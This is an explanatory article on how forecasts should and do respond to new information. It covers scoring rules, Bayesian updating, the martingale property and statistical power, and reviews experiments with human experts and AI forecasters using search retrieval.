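# Why giving forecasters more information often fails to change their judgments

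## What does it mean for a forecast to respond to information?

A probability forecast states the chance, from 0 to 1, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. For example, a forecast might give a 0.7 chance that a central bank will raise its interest rate in September. People have long made such forecasts for governments, companies and betting markets, and in recent years AI systems have made them too. Both put much of their effort into gathering information, which should make their forecasts more accurate and usually change them. But experiments often find no improvement in accuracy, and sometimes the forecast hardly changes.

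*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) discusses a trial in which AI chatbots gave novices no significant help with laboratory work. This result surprised most of the 65 forecasters in the study, but 30 of them did not change their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused disease outbreak. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave three AI models extra background facts on 202 forecasting questions and found no significant gain in accuracy.

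The two findings concern different things, although they sound alike. Parry and colleagues counted how many people changed their forecasts. Schneider and Schramm scored models' forecasts against what later happened, so their result doesn't show whether the models changed their forecasts at all.

### People, models and search

The strongest human forecasters in this research are superforecasters, people with a documented record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) spread 200 questions across 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public, and put the same questions to 17 language models. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the public's and the best model's. Their lead over the models has since shrunk or disappeared. In summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely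 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. However, it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

A language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It answers a question by making that prediction repeatedly. An AI forecaster is a language model, with or without search tools, used to make probability forecasts. Its built-in knowledge ends where its training text ends. If that text ends in January, the model has no information about a poll from the following June unless the poll appears in its input.

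Retrieval means finding documents and putting them into that text. In the version Karger and colleagues used, a model writes queries for a news service, discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest, and the summaries go in beside the question. Newer systems search in several rounds. The agents in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) follow one line of inquiry, write down their current probability, the evidence so far and what to look up next, then discard the raw pages and start on another line. Retrieval adds input without changing the model itself, and the answer may not depend on the added documents.

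### Scoring a probability

Researchers can't tell from one event whether a forecast of 0.7 was right or wrong, so they average scores over many forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.22. Lower scores are better on both measures.

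| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The two scores diverge in the bottom row. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit, so a few near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong can dominate the average log loss. If extra information makes a forecaster bolder, log loss penalizes the bold mistakes much more than the Brier score does.

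Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 0.7 probability can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if they say 0.7, and a worse score of 0.25 if they say 0.9. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) dates the Brier score to 1950 and traces the wider theory's development in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

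Small errors in a probability have little effect on a forecast's expected score. The expected penalty on the Brier score is the square of the error, so a forecast that misses the true chance by 0.1 loses only 0.01, and luck easily hides a difference that small. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that a forecaster who is off by 0.1 on every question still has about a 16% chance of outscoring a rival who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. Information could therefore move every forecast in a study by 0.1 in the right direction, and the average score might not show it.

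One also can't compare raw scores across different sets of questions, because they depend partly on how often the events happen. If it rains one day in ten, a person who forecasts 0.1 every morning gets a Brier score of 0.09 without using any information about that day's weather. If it rains on half of all days, a person who always forecasts 0.5 gets 0.25, with just as little information.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, so about 60% of the events that a forecaster puts at 60% should occur. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 0.3 every day has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague with a barometer says 0.5 on fifty of the days, of which 25 turn out wet, and 0.1 on the other fifty, of which five do.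 The colleague is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.17. Statisticians call the difference *resolution*, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently, and good information improves forecasts mainly by increasing it. Averages can hide this improvement, because the barometer moved every forecast by 0.2 but left the average forecast at 0.3.

AI forecasters can fall short in this respect. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) took 150 open questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. Every two days they stored the results from four web search services for each question, and later had models forecast from those results. The average of four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution.

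### What a piece of evidence is worth

Whether a forecast ought to move depends on the evidence, and probability theory has an exact rule for it. The prior is the probability a forecaster holds before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability held after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Bayes' rule ties them together most simply in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

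posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a bill has a prior probability of 0.2 of becoming law by December, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A committee then schedules a vote on it. If committees do this for 60% of the bills that become law and 15% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 60/15 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5. Counting bills gives the same answer. Of 100 such bills, 20 become law and 80 don't, and committees schedule votes on 12 of the 20 and 12 of the 80. Half of the 24 bills with scheduled votes therefore become law, so the probability is 0.5 for a forecaster who learns only that a vote is scheduled.

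Suppose a newspaper prints a long profile of the bill's sponsor, and newspapers print such profiles as often for bills that pass as for bills that fail. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the forecast should stay at 0.2, however much the reader learned about the sponsor. Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from 1, and much relevant-sounding material is not diagnostic.

So an unchanged forecast may be a good response. Chai and colleagues grade an AI agent's research step by step, and they do not penalize the agent for keeping its probability when further searching has turned up no reason to revise it.

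### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A study of how forecasters respond to information can test whether the information reached the forecaster, whether the forecast changed, whether accuracy improved, and whether confidence rose. Each of these can happen without the one listed after it.

A forecaster first needs *access* to information, which researchers cannot take for granted with AI forecasters. When Tao and colleagues sent similar queries to the four search services, about four in five of the web addresses returned appeared in only one service's results. One of their questions concerned an album's first-week sales. Every service returned projections of 46,000 units or fewer, while the market probability of more than 50,000 was 0.99, and the album opened with 61,000. A model that kept its forecast low there had never seen the decisive fact. Another question asked whether more than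 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer would be yes only if traffic reached that maximum. Three of them weighed this fact badly and gave probabilities between 0.43 and 0.60, while the market probability was 0.06.

*Movement* in a forecast has a direction and a size, and studies often record only one of them. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a paper on how language models revise probabilities, points out that earlier tests of reasoning with new facts checked whether a model moved in the right direction but not how far. Studies that use real news have a different problem, because one article may bear on several events at once and the researchers do not control whether it makes an event more or less likely. One such study, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), compares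 models' revisions after news with those of human forecasters.

A forecast can move in the right direction without gaining *accuracy*. Suppose the evidence warrants 0.5 and a forecaster moves from 0.4 to 0.6, twice as far as they should. The forecast goes from 0.1 too low to 0.1 too high, so the expected Brier score is 0.26 both before and after. This is over-reaction, moving a forecast more than the evidence warrants, and here it cancels the whole benefit of the information. Under-reaction, moving a forecast less than the evidence warrants, would have kept some of that benefit, since a move to 0.45 lowers the expected score to 0.2525.

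Tao and colleagues observed something close to this in a real model. Their set-up normally let Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash carry its last forecast, its reasons and a set of notes from one round of evidence to the next. When they removed all of these and showed the model only the newest search results, its average revision nearly doubled, from 0.045 to 0.084. Its Brier score, averaged over the life of each question, worsened slightly, from 0.228 to 0.237. The extra movement was mostly noise, since the share of revisions in the same direction as the market's fell from 59% to 50%, the rate expected by chance.

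Averages can hide movement as well. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, put questions to OpenAI's GPT-5 with and without up to ten news snippets each. On finance questions the news improved its Brier score from 0.26 to 0.23. On entertainment questions the score worsened from 0.24 to 0.27. Pool the two groups, which were of equal size, and the average is 0.25 with the news and 0.25 without it. A reader who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that the model had ignored the news. With 25 questions in each group either change could be luck, but luck in the outcomes cannot explain why the scores differ at all, since the outcomes were the same both times. The forecasts must have moved. (Over all six subjects in the experiment GPT-5 did somewhat better with news.)

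A good score is also weak evidence that a forecaster handled its information well. Chai and colleagues examined 150 runs by AI agents on 30 live questions, looking for faults such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes in probability. Runs with faults ended on the correct outcome about as often as runs without them. Thirty questions is a small sample, but the finding is consistent with MacKay's calculations about luck.

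*Confidence* is the hardest of the four to define. In a yes-or-no forecast it can mean how close the probability is to 0 or 1, or it can mean a separate report of how sure the forecaster feels. The two can differ. A person with an unfamiliar coin says 0.5 for heads, and says 0.5 again after a thousand tosses have come out even, but now has good reason to be sure of it. Separate reports of confidence are somewhat informative. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test of language models on football matches, the models' favoured result occurred 49.8% of the time when they reported the least confidence and 73.1% when they reported the most. That comparison is between different forecasts, however, and doesn't show what happens when a forecaster gets more information about the same one. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three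 studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information.

Many studies cited as evidence that information changes nothing measured only accuracy. Schneider and Schramm compared the log loss of forecasts made with and without extra facts, but did not report how much the facts changed the forecasts. Karger and colleagues also compared scores, and found in 2024 that recent news did not improve the forecasts of the models of the time. The result has not held for every later system. Search results improved the Brier scores of all four models in the main comparison by Tao and colleagues, significantly for two of them. When the score does stay flat, the model may never have used the text, or it may have changed its forecast on every question, with gains on some offsetting losses on others. Someone trying to fix the forecaster would need to know which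 happened, because a model that never used the text should give it more weight, but telling the other model to do the same could make it worse.

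## How far should a forecast move when new information arrives?

Suppose a forecaster gives a port strike this month a prior probability of 0.30. Tomorrow's trade paper may report that the union has hired halls for mass meetings. The probability of such a report is 0.8 if a strike is coming and 0.4 if it is not, because unions sometimes hire halls as a bluff. Forecasters rarely know figures like these, but with them we can calculate exactly how far the forecast should move.

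Out of 100 ports in this position, 30 will have a strike, and the report will appear at 24 of those. The other 70 will have no strike, and the report will appear at 28 of them. Strikes follow 24 of the 52 reports, so the forecast should rise to 24/52, or 0.46, if the report appears. If it doesn't appear, the forecast should fall to 6/48, or 0.125, because 6 of the 48 ports without a report will have a strike. A missing report should move the forecast slightly more than a report does, although a forecaster who wasn't watching for the report would not notice it was missing.

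Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are a convenient measure of forecasts because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. The report has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the log-odds from any starting point. This raises a forecast of 0.30 to 0.46, but a forecast of 0.02 only to 0.04. Near 0 or 1, a tiny change in probability can be a full response to good evidence.

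A forecaster's *evidence sensitivity* is the change in their log-odds divided by the log of the likelihood ratio. A correct update has a sensitivity of 1. A forecaster who moves from 0.30 to 0.38 after reading the report has a sensitivity of about 0.5, and one who moves from 0.30 to 0.63 has a sensitivity of 2.

### Why forecasters can't predict their own revisions

The night before the paper comes out, the forecaster already knows the two places the forecast can go and how likely each is. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

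0.52 × 0.4615 + 0.48 × 0.125 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

which is the prior. This is no accident of the numbers. The chance of a report times the chance of a strike given a report is the chance of getting both. The same holds for a strike without a report, and the two together make up the whole chance of a strike. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*: the expected posterior equals the prior. A forecaster who expects to be at 0.35 next week should say 0.35 today.

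The expected revision to a correct forecast is zero, but a rise need not be as likely as a fall. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If the chance of a gaffe is 1% a day and 70 days remain, the forecast that he will win should be 0.495, rising to 0.50 after a day without a gaffe and falling to 0 after a gaffe. On most such questions, a correct forecast will rise slowly for weeks, and a critic who looked at only one of them might wrongly conclude that the forecaster was under-reacting.

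Other people can sometimes predict a revision that the forecaster cannot. Suppose Anne gives the strike a probability of 0.30 and Bob gives it 0.60, and they agree on how often reports appear when a strike is coming and when one isn't. Bob will move to 0.75 if a report appears and 0.33 if none does. He expects these to average 0.60, but Anne thinks a report is less likely, so she expects them to average 0.55. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove more generally that, under certain conditions, each person expects better information to bring the other's estimate closer to their own prior. So if an outside observer can predict a forecaster's revisions and is right on average, the forecaster started from a poor prior or is updating badly.

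### How movement relates to accuracy

The expected Brier penalty for an error is the error squared. So when evidence moves the right probability from p to q, moving the forecast from p to q reduces the expected penalty by (q − p)². In the example, the reduction is 0.162² if the report appears and 0.175² if it doesn't, and the average, weighted by their chances, is 0.028.

The same gain can be worked out in another way. A forecaster who says the right probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 0.30. After the paper comes out it is 0.249 with a report and 0.109 without one, or 0.182 on average. The fall is again 0.028. (The report itself raises the figure, so a forecaster who reads it has learned something and should be *less* certain than before.)

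Augenblick and Rabin build their paper on this equality. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p). They prove that, for a forecaster who updates correctly, expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever process produces the evidence. For a single revision from p to q, squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). Since the average of q is p, the average difference is zero.

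If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared revisions on a question, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a woman who puts the chance of a Republican election win at 35%, then 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her squared revisions so far sum to 0.21, while the expected average for the whole campaign is 0.23. But this one question isn't enough to show that she updates incorrectly. For a forecaster who starts at 0.5, where the expected average is 0.25, the simplest version of their test rejects correct updating only if the total exceeds 5. With further work, they lower this threshold to about 2.1.

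The table uses the port example to show what the identity can detect. It gives expected values for three forecasters who share the prior of 0.30 and differ only in evidence sensitivity.

| Evidence sensitivity | Forecast with report | Forecast without report | Squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) | Gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.125 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
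| 2 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.068 | 0.010 |

In the last column, the forecaster who under-reacts to the certainty gained loses less accuracy than the one who over-reacts. Halving the correct response keeps more than three quarters of the available accuracy, while doubling it keeps about a third. A cautious forecaster who doesn't know how strong the evidence is therefore has some reason to err on the side of moving too little.

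For well-calibrated forecasters, the amount a forecast moves also measures how much information they use. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) shows that the variance of a calibrated forecast rises as the forecaster uses more information, and that this variance equals the forecast's covariance with the outcome. In the example, both are 0.028. If a forecast is not calibrated, extra variance may be just noise.

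### Why a null result on accuracy is weak evidence

The gain of 0.028 is an average over many questions, so on a single question a forecaster who updates correctly may well score worse than one who stayed at 0.30.

| Report appears? | Strike happens? | Probability | Gain in Brier score from updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.200 |
| Yes | No | 0.28 | −0.123 |
| No | Yes | 0.06 | −0.276 |
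| No | No | 0.42 | 0.074 |

The correct update worsens the score 34% of the time. With weaker evidence, it can move the forecast away from the truth more often than not. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, a woman gives a 0.1 chance that a die is loaded, in which case it lands on five 20% of the time instead of one time in six. If the die is loaded, her first throw still has an 80% chance of showing another number, in which case she correctly lowers her probability to 0.096. The other 20% of the time, she raises it to 0.118. Her average posterior is 0.1006, so on average she gets only slightly closer to the truth.

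The gains in the table have a standard deviation of 0.14, five times their mean. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. At the conventional 5% significance level, a study that compares forecasts with and without the information on the same questions needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.141 / 0.0283)² ≈ 200

questions. With 100 it would detect the gain about half the time, and with 50 about 29% of the time.

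Those figures assume a forecaster who responds perfectly to fairly strong evidence. If the report were weaker evidence, appearing with probability 0.6 before a strike and 0.4 otherwise, the study would need about 920 questions. The 202 questions that Schneider and Schramm gave their models would be enough for the stronger report but far too few for the weaker one. Finding out from scores whether a forecaster uses evidence well is harder still. In the original example, telling a sensitivity of 0.5 from a sensitivity of 1 takes about 960 questions.

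The questions must also be independent. Fifty questions about one war or one election may depend on the same few events and provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated ones. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation by a staff member at the forecasting site Metaculus, tested a perfect forecaster against others with random errors. Even with 100 independent questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the perfect forecaster did significantly better less than half the time.

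A study can therefore find "no significant improvement" even when forecasters respond perfectly to the information. The confidence interval is more useful. If it excludes a gain of 0.028, the forecaster did not gain that much from the information. An interval from −0.01 to 0.05 includes both no gain and a gain of 0.028, so it shows very little. Researchers can also measure directly how far forecasts move, which takes far fewer questions because the result doesn't depend on luck in the outcomes.

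### When the forecast should stay where it is

A forecaster may already know the information. Someone who read a report yesterday and now puts the probability at 0.46 should stay at 0.46 when a researcher hands them the same report today. Outsiders often can't tell what information a forecast already reflects. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) compares prices on Kalshi, an American prediction market, with a Reuters poll of professional forecasters, and tests whether the last surprise in an economic release pushes the two apart. The study cautions that finding no such effect wouldn't show that traders ignored the surprise, since both groups may have taken it into account to the same degree.

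New text may also repeat old evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and sees heads, so the probability that it is two-headed is 2/3. If a second person reports seeing heads on that same flip, the probability stays at 2/3. If they saw heads on a separate flip of the same coin, it rises to 4/5. Each witness would forecast 2/3 in either case, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether the combined probability should be 2/3 or 4/5.

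Likewise, a second newspaper that copies the story about the union halls adds no evidence, so the forecast should stay at 0.46. An independent second report that is equally diagnostic should raise it to 0.63. A reader who mistakes the copy for an independent report will also move to 0.63, as a forecaster with a sensitivity of 2 would.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 warrants a change that may be too small to report. A ratio of 1.1 raises a forecast from 0.30 to 0.32, which a forecaster who rounds to the nearest 0.05 will still report as 0.30. Several articles together can also warrant little or no change if they conflict. A story with a ratio of 2 and another with a ratio of 1/2 cancel exactly, even if the reader learned a lot from both.

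Evidence that bears only loosely on an event should move a forecast only slightly. Suppose a supermarket chain has a 0.10 chance of reporting a loss this quarter if a port strike happens and a 0.08 chance if it doesn't. News that raises the probability of the strike from 0.30 to 0.46 should raise the probability of a loss from 0.086 to 0.089. In the study by Parry and colleagues, 30 forecasters kept their estimate of outbreak risk after a surprising laboratory result. They may have been right to do so if they thought the link between novices' laboratory skills and outbreaks was this weak.

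Updating on information from an unreliable source takes more care. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) models a person who hears an account of how often a source produces each kind of signal but does not fully believe that account. The person gives it probability τ and gives probability 1 − τ to an alternative theory of where the signal came from. They then average the two sets of likelihoods using those weights and apply Bayes' rule as usual.

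Suppose the port forecaster thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the trade paper is honest and a 0.5 chance that it prints strike rumours every day to sell copies. The chance of a report is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if a strike is coming and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.29, so a report should move the forecast from 0.30 to 0.36 instead of 0.46. But if no report appears, the forecast should fall to 0.125, because a paper that prints rumours every day would have printed one. A forecaster can therefore have good reason to discount a source's reports and still need to update when it reports nothing.

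In Noor and Yang's model, trust changes with the signal too. A report is more likely from the rumour-monger than from an honest paper, so seeing one lowers the forecaster's trust from 0.5 to 0.34. Trust falls most after signals that an honest source would rarely send. If an honest paper would print the story with probability 0.08 before a strike and 0.04 otherwise, the ratio is still 2, but a forecaster with the same doubts should raise the forecast of a strike only to 0.31. Noor and Yang compare this to a message asking for money, which suggests trouble when it comes from a relative but a scam when it comes from a work acquaintance, who would almost never ask.

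They prove that whenever the alternative theory makes the signal uninformative, as here, the person moves no further than full trust would warrant. An observer who knows that the paper is honest would therefore see the forecaster under-react to its reports. Forecasts that start at 0.30 would fall to 0.24 on average, which appears to violate the martingale property. Under the forecaster's own beliefs about the paper, the average is still 0.30.

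### What if nobody knows the likelihood ratio?

For most real news, no one has counted how often similar stories come before similar events, and reasonable people will disagree about it. If the chance of a false alarm at the port is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the forecast should go to 0.63, and if it is 0.6, the forecast should go to 0.36. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, which tests models on real news, uses the revisions of a human crowd as a stand-in for the correct ones. It justifies this on the grounds that crowds reliably move in a rational way even where their probabilities are biased. This is an assumption, and a model that corrected an error the crowd shared would score lower for doing so.

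Forecasters may disagree even about whether new information should raise or lower a forecast. Suppose a government cuts fuel tax, and two analysts each give an early election a prior of 0.30. One thinks governments cut taxes when they are about to call an election. She puts the probability of a tax cut at 0.8 if an early election is coming and 0.4 if it isn't, and raises her forecast to 0.46. The other thinks unpopular governments cut taxes to buy time, so he reverses the two probabilities and lowers his forecast to 0.18. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) work out when the same data should make two people with opposing beliefs both surer, both less sure, or one surer and the other less sure. In simulations for *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), they found it relatively common, among the Bayesian models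 they considered, for both people to become surer.

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, shows that if forecasters may hold any beliefs about how signals arise, almost any pattern of revisions to the forecast of a yes-or-no event is consistent with Bayes' rule. The rule requires only that a forecaster who starts at exactly 0 or 1 stays there. The martingale property becomes testable only if researchers also assume that forecasters have correct beliefs about how often each signal appears. A forecaster who fails the test may therefore be reasoning badly or may be reasoning well from false beliefs.

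This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to prove people irrational. It matters less for judging forecasts, because false beliefs also make forecasts less accurate. Noor and Yang's distrustful reader is perfectly logical, but will still forecast strikes worse than someone who knows that the paper is honest.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst challenges the martingale property. In *Rational Polarization*, he accepts that under the standard Bayesian assumptions, differences in background beliefs or trust cannot make it rational for people to predict which way their own opinions will drift. But he rejects those assumptions when evidence is ambiguous, meaning the rational response to it isn't obvious, and proves that such evidence can make predictable shifts rational. Much political and economic news is ambiguous in this way. Even if such a shift is rational, the forecasts before and after it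 cannot both be accurate on average. If a large set of forecasts averages 0.30 in January and 0.25 in March, at most one of those averages can match how often the events happened.

Even when the likelihood ratio is unknown, we can check whether a forecaster's planned updates are consistent. We can ask in advance how likely the report is to appear and what they would forecast with it and without it. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the current forecast. Someone at 0.30 who thinks the report has an even chance of appearing, and would go to 0.60 if it did, must go to 0 if it doesn't. If they say they would go to 0.25, their forecasts are inconsistent, because they average 0.425 instead of 0.30.

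With many questions, one can test whether earlier forecasts predict later revisions, as *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) does for language models. One can also compare how much forecasts move with how much uncertainty falls. Augenblick and Rabin did this for more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. This comparison can catch errors that calibration misses. For example, a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence can be perfectly calibrated at every date and still change their forecasts far too much.

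In the movement test, random variation in a forecaster's answers looks like over-reaction. Variation with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.005 to the expected excess of movement over uncertainty reduction at each revision. That is more than enough to hide the shortfall of the forecaster in the port example whose sensitivity was 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin calculate, however, that only implausibly large noise could explain their 20%. The test also cannot detect any error in a revision that starts from 0.5, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

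Opposite errors can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, so a data set that mixes the two might pass the test even if few of the updates in it are correct.

The test's most important limitation here is that it cannot detect a forecaster who ignores the evidence. Someone who stays at 0.30 whatever the trade paper prints shows no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so movement and uncertainty reduction match. They are even well calibrated, like the forecaster who says 0.3 for rain every day. Augenblick and Rabin point out that this person's forecasts look just like those of someone who never received the signal. A researcher can distinguish these forecasters only by controlling who sees the report.

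## Do people forecast better when they are given more information?

In the 1960s, psychologists began to control what forecasters see, usually by giving the same people more and more facts about the same case. In the best-known of these experiments, accuracy hardly improved but confidence rose a lot. Later studies have found that some information does help, such as how often an event usually happens or how far off the forecaster was last time.

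### Case files, horse races and football games

In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychologists became much more confident as they read more of a case file, but their accuracy hardly changed. Oskamp gave 32 psychologists with varying amounts of experience a file in four parts, each covering a period of one person's life. After each part, they answered 25 questions about the person's personality. Richards Heuer describes the study in *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter of his book for CIA analysts, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. However, every question concerned the same person. If the later parts of the file had little bearing on the answers, reading them could not have improved accuracy much, and the psychologists' only clear mistake was becoming so much more confident.

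In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic described an experiment with eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' records. He showed them a list of 88 facts from such records, including the weight a horse will carry and the days since its last race. Each handicapper chose the 5 facts he would most like to have, then the 10, 20 and 40. The handicapper then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races, with all names removed, four times, once with each number of facts.

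According to the online text *Additional information*, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time at every level of information, from 5 facts to 40, while their average confidence in the pick rose from 19% to more than 30%. They were close to calibrated with 5 facts, and the extra facts made them overconfident. If picks win 17% of the time, giving them a 19% chance yields an expected Brier score of 0.141, and giving them a 30% chance yields a worse score of 0.158.

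The extra facts affected the handicappers' judgments even though their accuracy stayed flat. When Slovic had them judge races a second time with the same information, their rankings changed more between the two attempts if they had more facts. A forecaster's *noise floor* is how much their answers vary when they are asked the same question again with no new information. Extra information raised it here, and the added randomness may have cancelled whatever the useful facts contributed.

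The experiment was small. Of the eight handicappers, three became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate and three stayed the same. Someone who picks 17% of winners will get about seven right in 40 races, give or take two or three, so luck alone could easily produce that split. The handicappers had also chosen the first five facts as the best, so the experiment tested only the value of the sixth to the fortieth most useful facts, which one would expect to be low.

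Tsai and colleagues found that accuracy improved slightly as forecasters received more information. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of their three studies in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). Experts on American college football predicted the winners and margins of games between unnamed teams. They first saw six measures of each team's performance that season, such as average yards gained, and then received six more at a time until they had 30. They picked 63% of winners with six measures and 67% with 30, while their average confidence rose from 68% to 79%.

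We can calculate how much this extra confidence hurt the forecasts by supposing that everyone had stated the group's average confidence as the probability that their chosen team would win. Their expected Brier score would have been 0.236 with either six or 30 measures, because the better picks would have improved it by 0.012 and the growing overconfidence would have worsened it by the same amount. If their confidence had stayed at 68%, the score would have improved to 0.221. The extra statistics were useful, but the experts lost the benefit by overestimating how useful they were.

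### Why does confidence grow faster than accuracy?

A forecaster who learns something useful should on average become more confident. In the football study, an increase of four percentage points would have matched the gain in accuracy, but the experts' confidence rose by eleven. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not allow for the limits on their ability to use what they read, and so respond to the amount of information they have received even though they have used only part of it in their judgments.

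Other experiments support this explanation. In one that Heuer describes, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities from figures such as each company's earnings growth and dividend yield, then explained how much weight they had given each figure. Weights that the researchers estimated statistically from the predictions described the analysts' judgments better than the analysts' own explanations did. Heuer counts at least eight such studies in various fields. Experts typically thought they were combining many factors when a few accounted for most of their judgments. One suggested reason is that people remember having thought about each factor at some point but don't notice that they rarely consider more than one or two at once. A handicapper with 40 facts may therefore rely on about five of them and feel as sure as if he had used them all.

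Facts about the same horse or team also overlap. A team that gains a lot of yards will usually score a lot of points, so someone who already knows the first figure learns less from the second, though it can still feel like independent confirmation. Markman adds that when people have more facts, they start to form general impressions, such as how good a team's passing attack is, and can pick the statistics that fit the story they already favour.

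More information doesn't always make people overconfident. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people either for a single best estimate of a quantity or for a range, with a 5% chance that the true value lay below it and a 5% chance that it lay above it. The ranges were too narrow, as they usually are in such studies, but people with more information made better predictions and set wider ranges, so they were less overconfident. Those with less information gave more extreme estimates and were more certain of them. The form of the question may matter. A football expert who picks a winner can treat each new statistic as support for that pick, while someone who has to set a range may be more likely to notice when the facts conflict. Heuer also notes that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence.

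### What does useless information do?

In *Information Illusion*, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025) asked 196 business students to forecast the prices of three stocks three months ahead, with cash prizes for the most accurate. The students also gave upper and lower limits for each price, set so that the price had at most a 5% chance of passing each one. For the first stock they saw only a price chart and past returns. For another they also saw figures from the company's accounts. For the remaining stock they saw all of this plus details such as the number of employees, the location of the headquarters and general remarks about why stock prices change.

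| Average answer | Least information | Medium | Most information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had all the relevant information (0 to 10) | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Expected return over three months | −0.2% | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| Spread of expected returns across students (standard deviation) | 7.2 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| Risk implied by the student's own limits (standard deviation) | 7.3% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Chance of winning no prize | 73% | 75% | 76% |

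The students felt better informed when they had more to read, but their average forecasts and their limits did not change significantly, and their accuracy on the same stock did not depend on how much they had seen. Their confidence did not rise on the other two measures, as they set limits just as wide and became slightly less hopeful of winning a prize. Oehler and colleagues suggest that some students may have expected their rivals to make better use of the extra material.

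Forecasts varied more for the two stocks with more information, so the extra information may have changed individual students' forecasts without changing the average. However, the stock with the least information always came first and had a flat price history, while the other two had been rising or falling. These differences could also explain the wider spread.

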